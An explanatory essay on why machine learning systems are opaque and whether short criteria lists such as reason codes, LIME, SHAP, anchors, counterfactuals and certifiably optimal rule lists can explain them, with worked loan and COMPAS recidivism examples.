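# Why machine learning systems are opaque, and whether short lists of criteria can explain them

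## Why machine learning systems are hard to understand

Machine learning produces software that derives its method from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to score loan applications, email providers use it to filter spam, and companies use it to make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such software can run accurately for years even though nobody, including its makers, can state the rule by which it turns an input into an output. This is usually called opacity. Opacity is always relative to a person, because a system is opaque to whoever cannot follow how it gets from input to output. A model that is too complex to follow, secret, or both is called a black box.

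People who must act on a machine learning system's outputs, or who are affected by them, generally receive a short list instead of a full account of how the system produced them. The list may give the main reasons for a refused loan, the inputs that counted most towards a score, a few if-then rules, or the principles a chatbot should follow. These are all criteria lists, which are short, readable accounts of how a system decides. How much they can explain depends a good deal on why the system is opaque.

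### How a model comes out of data

A lender might have records of 50,000 past loans. Each record lists features, which are input variables such as age, income or number of missed payments, and whether the loan was repaid. An engineer chooses a form for the model, such as a weighted sum, which multiplies each feature by a number called a weight and adds up the results. A high total is treated as a sign of default. The weights are arbitrary at first. A training procedure applies the formula to the records, measures how far the totals are from the real outcomes, and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After many thousands of repetitions, the weights fit the past records well, and the lender applies the formula to people whose outcomes are still unknown.

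People choose the records, the features, the form of the model and what counts as an error, but nobody chooses the weights. The philosopher Kathleen Creel notes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a machine learning system therefore contains at least two algorithms. Engineers write the learning algorithm, but nobody writes the decision procedure it produces, and a thorough knowledge of the first is not enough to understand the second.

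*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper mainly about military uses, treats this as opacity in principle. A person may be unable to tell which parts of the finished program come from direct human input, which follow logically from that input, and which are statistical products of the data. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary from October 2026, gives the popular version, that neural networks are "grown, like a plant, rather than constructed, like a bridge". This is true, and it explains why there is no author to ask about the rule. But learning from data does not by itself make a rule unreadable, since a weighted sum with six features can also be learned from data and anyone can read it.

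### Secrecy, training and the algorithms themselves

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the technology researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity that public debate tends to conflate. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies and states, which often hide how their systems work as trade secrets. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people lack the training to read code even when it is public. The third comes from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they are useful. Disclosure would end the secrecy, and education or a hired expert would deal with the illiteracy, but these remedies do little about the third form, which persists even for a trained engineer with full access.

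Burrell's argument relies on two small examples. One is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to recognise an 8 would probably mention two loops, one on top of the other. The network does not divide the task into loops, bars and diagonals. When Burrell displayed the weights of its internal units as pictures, they showed patches of light and dark that did not match any part of a digit a person would name.

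Her other example is a spam filter that gives every word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message, ignoring their order. She ran it on a common type of scam email, in which a stranger offers a fortune for help moving money abroad. A human reader recognises this type of scam at once, but the filter has no representation of it and only computes a total from many words, a lot of them ordinary.

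The spam filter is the more instructive case for criteria lists because its form is so simple. Anyone with access could print every weight accurately, but people still could not read the numbers as a reason for the filter's decisions. Burrell traces the problem to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation" (quoted in Creel).

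### What following a system would involve

Much of the later literature on opacity starts from a definition the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave when writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on knowledge of its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro concludes from this that opacity varies with the person and the moment, so study can reduce it, and that it comes in degrees, although in the essential case a person's capacities limit how far it can be reduced. On this view, a criteria list could make a model less opaque without making it transparent, and it would be unfair to judge the list a failure only because it leaves something out.

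The obstacle to understanding a machine learning system is the size of its computations rather than their speed. Checking every step of a long computation could take more than a human lifetime, and whoever finished would still not know how the steps combined to produce the result. Humphreys put part of the blame on speed, since computers work too fast for humans to follow in detail. *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies his idea to language models, arguing that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time. Creel rejects speed as the issue, and she seems right, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, yet a programmer can check it afterwards from the code and the logs.

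Humphreys concluded that where opacity cannot be eliminated, computational science must stop insisting on transparency and improve its models by trial and error. Creel argues against this conclusion by dividing transparency into three kinds of knowledge, any of which a person can have without the others.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models can lose it when programmers add kludges, which are local patches made to get the model running rather than for any theoretical reason. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey lacked it until they computed the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors previously unknown in their field.

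Run transparency concerns one particular run, with its actual hardware and data. In one of Creel's two examples, cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code would not reveal this. In the other, courts use risk scores that draw on a defendant's prior arrests. Where police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the bias enters through the data, so the defendant cannot find it in the algorithm or the code.

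Creel writes only about opacity that defeats skilled people, not opacity due to secrecy or lack of training, but her division is useful for ordinary decisions too. Someone whose bank turned her down might want to know the bank's rule, whether the software applies that rule correctly, or whether her file contains somebody else's missed payments. A reason such as "three missed payments" reveals little about the algorithm, but it provides some valuable run transparency by letting her notice that the payments are not hers.

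### Why complexity defeats listing

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose a lender's model puts a typical applicant's risk of default at 5%. A short credit history alone raises the risk to 7%, high debt alone raises it to 8%, and both together raise it to 30%. Of that 25-point increase, 2 points come from the short history, 3 come from the debt, and the other 20 appear only when both are present.

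A list with one number per feature has to divide those 20 points by some convention. An even split brings the total for the history to 12 points and the total for the debt to 13. These numbers add up correctly, but they mislead the applicant about the debt, which she can do something about. Paying it off would lower her risk by 23 points, from 30% to 7%, not by 13.

The list could mention this one interaction separately, but finding such interactions is difficult because there are so many candidates. A model with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. For 100 features, which is not many, that makes 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 groups of four. An auditor who spent one minute on each triple would need 2,695 hours, or about 337 eight-hour days.

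These are counts of possible interactions. Most could be negligible in a given model, in which case a short list would omit little that matters, but this has to be measured for each model. A weighted sum cannot contain interactions, so 100 weights describe it completely. When a model's form allows every interaction, there is no guarantee that the ones missing from a short list are negligible.

### Inside large neural networks

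Neural networks have a great deal of this flexibility. An early forerunner, the perceptron of 1958, returned one if a weighted sum of its inputs passed a threshold and zero otherwise. Modern networks stack many layers of such units, called neurons, and each layer combines the outputs of the layer before it. Creel observes that a person given the weights and an image could in principle trace the response of every neuron, at least in a smaller network, and arrive at the network's classification. The person would still not know why the classification was correct, how much each neuron contributed, or why a different network would sort images differently.

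Neural networks would be much easier to understand if each neuron represented one nameable concept, but training rewards accurate outputs and does not require this. Researchers found neurons that appeared to respond to several unrelated things, which they call polysemantic. The best-known one, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts as overlapping patterns across the same neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, for instance when concepts lie along directions that do not line up with single neurons.

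In October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged the view that neurons are this hard to interpret. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for that view. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internals of AI models, and had helped establish the older view. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped contour that cats' faces and car fronts share. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the size and training data unchanged, Cammarata puts the share of interpretable neurons in that layer at 99 to 100%.

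His figures for language models are less complete. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, found one main function for close to 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can fire) and two related functions for roughly 7%, with 2 to 4% still unexplained. A November follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable, but it comes from the same company and Cammarata is one of its authors.

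The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 2% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, and the 90% does come from a different model. IBTimes UK quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also found the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. According to Hindustan Times, he worries too that the explanations may be incomplete, because understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees nothing about the rest.

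Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. This is far lower than Cammarata's figure, but the two do not necessarily conflict. Cammarata's is about what makes a neuron fire, while Hilton's seems to be about how the model works as a whole.

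Researchers can now identify many more of the parts of frontier models, the most capable models of the day, than they could in 2023, but they still cannot fully explain how those parts produce an answer. As a result, according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), nobody has a dependable way to show that a dangerous mechanism is *absent* from a model, even when its weights are public.

### The kinds of criteria list

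Lenders send reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "too many recent credit applications". Data scientists more often use top features, the few features with the largest feature attributions. A feature attribution is a number that measures how much a feature contributed to one prediction. A related method, the counterfactual explanation, describes what would have had to differ for the decision to change, such as "with £4,000 less debt, the bank would have approved the loan".

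Another approach is to fit a surrogate, which is a simple model such as a few rules, to the outputs of the black box. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, does this for one case at a time. It runs the black box on inputs close to that case and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. Creel gives the example of a diagnostic system that weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and returns "flu". LIME gives the doctor a rationale that the system did not contain in readable form.

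All of these can be post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces for a finished model. A list of rules can also be the model itself. If a hospital scores patients by adding points from a card with six lines, the card is an inherently interpretable model and needs no separate explanation. Written principles, such as a developer's published statement of how its chatbot should behave, express what the developer intends. They sometimes play a role in training, but the finished model does not necessarily work by them.

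Lists also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Creel shows why neither can replace the other. A program too complex to understand as a whole may still have one path that anyone can trace, such as the one that leads straight to an error message, but someone who traces it learns almost nothing about the program.

The distinction between fidelity and faithfulness causes the most trouble. Fidelity is how well an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, while faithfulness is how well it matches what the model actually computes. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcode, and an analyst fits a surrogate that relies on income. If income and postcode are closely correlated in the lender's records, the surrogate might agree with the model in 95 cases out of 100. It would have high fidelity but poor faithfulness.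 If an applicant got a pay rise without moving house, the surrogate's output could change while the model's stayed the same. A further test, simulatability, is whether a person given the explanation and a new case can predict the model's output.

### Four views

The central question is whether a short list can explain a system whose internal workings are far more complex than the list, and for what purposes such an explanation would be good enough. Some hold that a short list of reasons is enough if it lets people understand a decision, challenge it or change the next one. Advocates of interpretable models reply that the model itself should be a short list of rules, at least where the stakes are high, so that the explanation matches the model exactly. Many who study the insides of networks hold that an explanation must trace the internal mechanism that produced the output, even when a list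 seems plausible. And some think that testing can replace explanation, much as doctors prescribe drugs based on trial results before anyone knows how the drugs work.

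## The view that a short list of reasons is enough

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set out the three aims this view relies on: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a different one next time. They argue that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic.

They also doubt that anyone could explain that logic to a loan applicant. The networks of the time had more than ten million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while human working memory holds about seven items. Any account short enough to follow would leave out nearly all the parameters. Defenders of short lists conclude that people should judge a list by how well it serves the purpose they need it for.

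### How people explain things to each other

Everyday explanations are short lists too. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications and found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and instead pick one or two causes out of a very large number.

One of his examples is a story that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky used in an experiment. A Mr Jones drives through a yellow light and dies when his car is hit by a truck, whose teenage driver is on drugs. The story is a few paragraphs long, but a full diagram of it contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine being a relative of Mr Jones and to finish a sentence beginning "if only". In the version where he took an unusual route home, people tended to change the route. In the version where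 he left work early, they more often changed that. When they imagined being the driver's family, they more often changed something the driver had done.

Miller considers one pattern in this selection to be among the most important findings for explaining AI. People who ask why something happened generally want to know why it happened *rather than something else*, even if they don't name the alternative. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, "it has eight legs" is a good answer, and it needn't mention eyes or wings. If someone asks why it labelled another picture a fly rather than a beetle, the number of legs doesn't help, because both have six. The answer is that the animal in the picture has five eyes, while a beetle has two.

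Miller also adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a question like this is often easier to answer than a plain "why?", because the explainer only needs to know what differs between the two cases, not all the causes. This is probably the best argument for short lists, because it means a list can fully answer a narrow question about a system that nobody fully understands.

Researchers still use Miller's account, for instance in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), but it does not support every kind of list. Miller separates finding the causes of a decision from explaining it, and a table of features with a number beside each is closer to finding causes. He also says that people are biased in how they select causes. An explainer who wants to win someone's trust may do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one, so people's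 satisfaction with a short list is weak evidence that the list is right.

### One refusal explained in four ways

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula 70 − 30*m* − 10*ms* and approves anyone who scores at least 60. The variable *m* is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, *s* is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term is an interaction, since a short history lowers the score by 10 points only when the applicant has also missed a payment. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, half have a short history, and the two are independent, so the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

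| Missed payment | Short history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70 | Approved |
| No | Yes | 70 | Approved |
| Yes | No | 40 | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | Refused |

The average score is 52.5. The applicant has both problems and scores 30. This model is a good test because anyone can read its formula and compare the lists with how the model actually works. The methods below can work without the formula, using only the scores the model returns.

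**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by describing the case in terms of things a person would recognise, such as the words in an email or the patches of an image. LIME then makes many altered copies of the case by removing some of these at random, and runs the black box on every copy. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

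L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the black box, π is the closeness of each copy to the original, and L adds up the squared differences between the outputs of *f* and *g*, multiplied by π. Ω is a penalty for complexity. In their experiments the penalty was a hard limit on the number of features, which they set at ten in simulations and six in one test with human volunteers. The length of a LIME list is therefore a choice about the reader, and it does not reveal how many features matter to the model.

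The lender's model has four possible inputs. Suppose LIME weights the applicant's own case at 1, cases with one change at 1/2, and the case with two changes at 1/4. The best fit is then about 74.4 − 36.7*m* − 6.7*s*, so her list would show −36.7 for the missed payment and −6.7 for the short history. This fit gives her a score of 31.1 instead of 30, because a weighted sum cannot reproduce an interaction exactly. If all four cases had equal weight, her list would show −35 and −5.

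Lists like this can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, twelve students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and ten trusted the model. After seeing which parts of each image LIME had picked out, 25 mentioned snow and only three trusted the model. Seeing the same photographs twice may account for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

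**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them in a method called SHAP, which starts from the average prediction and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. If the missed payment comes first, her expected score falls from 52.5 to 35, the average for people who have missed a payment. Revealing the short history then lowers it to 30. In this order, the missed payment contributes −17.5 and the short history contributes −5.

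The contributions depend on the order, however. If the short history comes first, it lowers her expected score by 2.5 points, from 52.5 to 50, and the missed payment then lowers it by 20, to 30. SHAP averages each contribution over the possible orders, which gives −18.75 for the missed payment and −3.75 for the short history. Together these account for the whole 22.5-point gap between her score and the average.

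For a model with M features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

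Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of giving each feature a number has three desirable properties. The numbers add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy). A feature that is absent from the case gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's number does not go down (consistency). With its usual settings, LIME violates local accuracy or consistency, and its score of 31.1 for the applicant slightly violates local accuracy.

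The exact calculation is impractical, since 100 features form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets. SHAP therefore relies on samples and often assumes that the features are independent. This assumption holds for the lender here, but with real records it can make SHAP average over people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

The uniqueness result shows that anyone who wants these three properties must divide the points in this way, but it does not establish that dividing up points is the right way to answer the applicant.

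An **anchor** is an if-then rule for which the model gives the same output in almost all the cases that satisfy it, say at least 95 out of 100, whatever their other features. For this applicant, "if there is a missed payment, the lender refuses" is a perfect anchor, since the score is then 40 or 30. "If the history is short, the lender refuses" is not an anchor, because it is right only half the time. The applicant can tell from the anchor that a longer history would not have saved her application. She cannot tell whether she would have got the loan without the missed payment, because the rule covers only cases with a missed payment.

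**Counterfactual explanations.** The standard example from Wachter and colleagues is an applicant who learns that the bank refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000. To find such statements, they take the mathematics of training and turn it around. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data, looking for the altered case x′ that minimises

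λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's real data, y′ is the output she wants, and d is the distance between the real and altered cases. The search raises λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. For d, they recommend dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which makes them easy to read.

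Here the search is simple enough to do by hand. Without the missed payment, the applicant's score would have been 70 and the lender would have approved the loan.

### Whether the selection is arbitrary

The SHAP list could harm this applicant. If she takes −18.75 as the points she would gain by removing the missed payment, she will expect a score of 48.75. Adding the 3.75 points for the short history brings her only to 52.5, so she may well conclude that she cannot qualify even if she fixes both problems. But removing the missed payment alone would raise her score to 70 and get her the loan. If she removed only the short history, she would score 40 and be refused again.

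SHAP's numbers correctly compare her score with the average score, which is itself below the threshold. LIME's numbers are a better guide to what she would gain, because they compare having a missed payment with not having one. But neither list shows that her short history stops mattering once the missed payment is gone.

Critics can therefore object that the choice of reasons is arbitrary. Different methods give different numbers for the same decision, as researchers have also found with real models, and somebody has to choose each method's settings. A lender could pick whichever list was most convenient.

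Defenders reply that the right selection depends on the question. Miller cites the philosopher Germund Hesslow, who argued that people's choice of causes cannot be arbitrary because different people choose in similar ways, guided by the contrast they have in mind. On this view, the four methods do not really compete. SHAP explains why the applicant's score is below average, the counterfactual explains what would have got her the loan, and the anchor explains why her other circumstances could not have helped. Sending her the SHAP values would be a mistake if she had asked how to get approved.

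I think this reply rebuts the claim that the lists contradict each other. But it leaves some arbitrariness, and the best evidence of this comes from Wachter and colleagues' own experiments. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Then they asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction.

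One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With the ordinary squared distance, the search recommended an LSAT score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which no student could achieve. With the distance the paper recommends, the search left his grade average unchanged and recommended an LSAT score of 34.9. The two searches used the same network, student and question, and differed only in how they defined a small change.

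Wachter and colleagues accept that no single definition suits every case. They suggest giving people several different counterfactuals and considering, for example, whether the person can change the feature. That would help, but someone still has to choose the counterfactuals, often the organisation whose decision is in dispute.

The same experiment shows that a correct list can fail to reveal a network's dependence on race. For the two black students in the examples, the closest counterfactual included being white, which exposed this dependence. The lists for the three white students did not mention race, so someone who saw only those lists could easily conclude that it played no part. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference, and they think large-scale statistical analysis is generally better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias. Their argument for short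 lists is therefore mainly about giving them to the people affected, and an auditor checking whether a model discriminates would need more than such a list.

### False models that still explain

A different objection is that post-hoc lists are not explanations. LIME fits a weighted sum to a model that does not compute one, and the two sometimes give different outputs. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection. He quotes Babic and colleagues, who think such methods leave people with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

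Fleisher admits that the explanation works differently from the black box and is not perfectly accurate, but he denies that it therefore provides little understanding. On his account, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the causal patterns behind it, and she can use that information. An explanation can meet this standard even if parts of it are false, as many scientific explanations do.

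The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract each other. No such molecules exist. The more complicated van der Waals equation is more accurate, but students still gain some understanding of gases from the simpler law.

A more extreme case is the model biologists use to explain how vampire bats could have evolved to feed regurgitated blood to other bats that failed to find food. The model assumes that bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. These assumptions are all false, but the model still shows why sharing food benefits each bat in the long run.

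Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods, like those in the ideal gas law, make an explanation simple enough to understand and mark what can safely be ignored. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, which signals to a physicist that this attraction hardly matters under the relevant conditions. Similarly, when LIME greys out everything in a photograph except a cat's face, it sets the influence of the background to zero. Fleisher adds that simplicity alone proves nothing, since anyone can make up a simple model that is false.

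Sullivan (2024) agrees in *SIDEs* that science has not historically demanded strict truth, but idealisations can go wrong. *SIDEs* describes a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. As a result, farms got a disproportionate share of the blame, and the simplification was later removed. The simplified nitrogen model and the gas law both contain falsehoods, so the presence of falsehoods cannot distinguish a good idealisation from a bad one.

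Unlike physicists, who know roughly when the gas law stops working, a loan applicant who receives two numbers doesn't know how far from her own case they remain accurate. The numbers themselves can also be unreliable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanations.

In the loan example, LIME and SHAP both put the missed payment first, so ignoring the interaction does no harm if the applicant only wants to know which of her two problems is worse, but it does if she wants to know whether a longer credit history would be worth waiting for. Fleisher's argument shows that a list that misrepresents a model can still give someone real understanding of it, but whether a particular list does so depends on what it leaves out and what the person plans to do with it.

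Fleisher himself is stricter about explanations meant to justify a decision. Most research on explanation, according to Zerilli (2022), aims to help people judge whether a decision was justified. Fleisher says that if a bank justifies refusing an applicant by pointing to her low income, then income must really have driven the decision. If something else did, the bank has failed to give her the explanation it owes her, even if she finds it helpful.

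### The comparison with human decision-makers

Defenders of short lists also ask why software should have to meet a standard that people do not. Young (2022) points out in an article for the British Psychological Society that judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. She reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more of algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

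Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions also have serious transparency problems, and argue that AI is little worse in some respects and better in others. They worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. If a loan officer's brief reasons are acceptable, a brief list of reasons from a model should be too.

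The double standard argument, as Hill presents it in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, has two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that if they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh describe two kinds of situation in which they think a higher standard for algorithms is justified.

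The second premise looks weaker than the first. If loan officers cannot explain their decisions properly, that may be a reason to ask more of them. It may also be easier to get better explanations from software. A lender can rerun its model without a missed payment in a fraction of a second, which is impossible with a loan officer who already knows about the payment.

The ability to rerun a model's decisions gives defenders of short lists a better argument than the charge of a double standard does. If the reason on a post-hoc list is a missed payment, anyone with access to the model can change that one entry in the application and see whether the decision changes. An applicant can't test a loan officer's explanation this way and has to take his word for it.

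## The view that the model itself should be a short list of rules

A post-hoc list has to be checked against the model it describes because the two are separate. If the model were itself a short list of rules, this check would be unnecessary. The best-known case for building models this way is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist who has worked on models for hospitals, courts and power grids, argues that where a decision can seriously harm someone, engineers should build an inherently interpretable model from the start rather than build a black box and explain it afterwards.

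Wachter and colleagues argued that because working memory is limited, applicants need something other than the model. Rudin concludes from the same limits that the model should be smaller.

Her idea of an interpretable model is broader than a short list. It covers any model whose form engineers have restricted to make it useful to someone or to fit what is known about the subject. She expects the right restriction to differ between fields, and she thinks that for tables of records, such as loan files, it is often a limit on the model's length.

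### Why a separate explanation falls short

Rudin's central argument is about fidelity. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. In the earlier loan example, the rule "refuse anyone with a missed payment and approve everyone else" gives the same decision as the lender's formula for all four kinds of applicant. A lender that only needs decisions could replace the formula with the rule.

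Any explanation that doesn't always agree with the black box is wrong in some cases. If a surrogate agrees with it 90% of the time, a lender with 10,000 applicants would have a wrong account of about 1,000 decisions. Rudin says that people cannot trust such explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

Defenders of short lists reply that a simplification can be useful without being exact, as Fleisher argued using the example of the ideal gas law. The 10% is also less damaging than it sounds, because the lender has both the black box and the surrogate and can compare their outputs for each applicant, withholding the explanation whenever they differ.

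This check cannot catch a surrogate that gives the right output for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is models that predict recidivism, here meaning another arrest after release. These models usually rely on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data she has used. A surrogate could therefore base its predictions on race and agree with the model almost every time, even if the model never uses race.

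Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She says COMPAS does not seem to be linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Her criticism does not affect ProPublica's other main finding, that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, because that finding comes from comparing scores with outcomes, which doesn't require a surrogate.

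Rudin accepts that surrogates have uses, but she would like researchers to call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they show how a model's outputs relate to the features. If a surrogate list is a summary, much of the dispute is about what people may use it for. A summary can help a bank notice that refusals rise with debt, but it cannot justify refusing a particular applicant. Fleisher makes nearly the same distinction.

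With a lender's complete rules, applicants could also work out every way to qualify and choose for themselves, which a list of reasons does not allow. A counterfactual explanation gives an applicant only one way, which somebody else has chosen. Rudin points out that the most useful one is whichever is easiest for the applicant, and the lender rarely knows which that is. One person may find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt, and another to find a better-paid job.

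Judges could also see what the rules leave out. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin thinks many of them may not know this.

### How a computer finds the best short list

People have written short rule lists by hand for decades, and computer programs have learned them from data since at least the 1980s. Most of these programs are greedy, meaning that they add one condition at a time, choose whichever helps most at that moment, and never reconsider earlier choices. Rudin says that such a program might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. When a greedy list performs badly, nobody can tell whether a better short list exists.

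Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe a program called CORELS that settles this. Rudin is one of the authors. CORELS looks for the list *d* with the lowest value of

R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK

where ℓ is the share of training records that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules, and λ is a price for each rule. In their work on recidivism, λ was 0.005. An extra rule was therefore worth having only if it corrected at least half a percent of the training records, or about 31 people out of 6,217.

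The program starts from a set of possible conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male", about 122 for the recidivism data. The order of the rules matters because the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. Three of the 122 conditions can be arranged in order in about 1.8 million ways, and five in about 25 billion.

CORELS avoids trying them all through a method called branch and bound, which builds lists one rule at a time and abandons a partial list once it cannot lead to the best one. Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and gets 33.5% of the records wrong. Its total is 0.335 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.350. The program reaches a partial list whose two rules have already misclassified 34.5% of all the records. Rules added further down cannot correct these mistakes, so every list that begins this way has a total of at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355. Because this is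 higher than 0.350, the program can discard all of these lists without checking them individually.

Other shortcuts reduce the search further. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the better order. It also finds people with identical recorded features but different outcomes. If one of two such people reoffended and the other didn't, any model that uses only those features must get one of them wrong, so the program can count that error in advance.

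This last shortcut mattered most for the recidivism data. Without it, CORELS ran for over two hours on average and had to stop before finishing, after using about 250 gigabytes of memory. With it, the program typically found the best list in about a second, then needed about a minute to prove that no other list was better.

Angelino and colleagues call this proof a certificate of optimality. It guarantees that no list made from the available conditions has a lower total on the training records. The list may still do poorly on new people, and a different kind of model might do better. The proof also doesn't show that the conditions cause anything, so the researchers warn against basing policy on lists like these.

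### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues used the records that ProPublica had collected on people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. After they removed incomplete records, 6,907 people remained. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. CORELS produced this list:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
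2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

To measure accuracy, they divided the records into ten parts, learned a list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The ten lists differed slightly, mainly in the age bands of the second rule, and a few had an extra rule. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between rounds, compared with 66.0% and 1.9 points for COMPAS. The half-point difference is too small to be meaningful, so it is fair to conclude that a few rules did as well as a commercial product with more than 130 inputs.

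The tie is less impressive because both methods were wrong about a third of the time. About 46% of the people were charged again, so predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time. These records may have contained little extra information that a more complex model could use.

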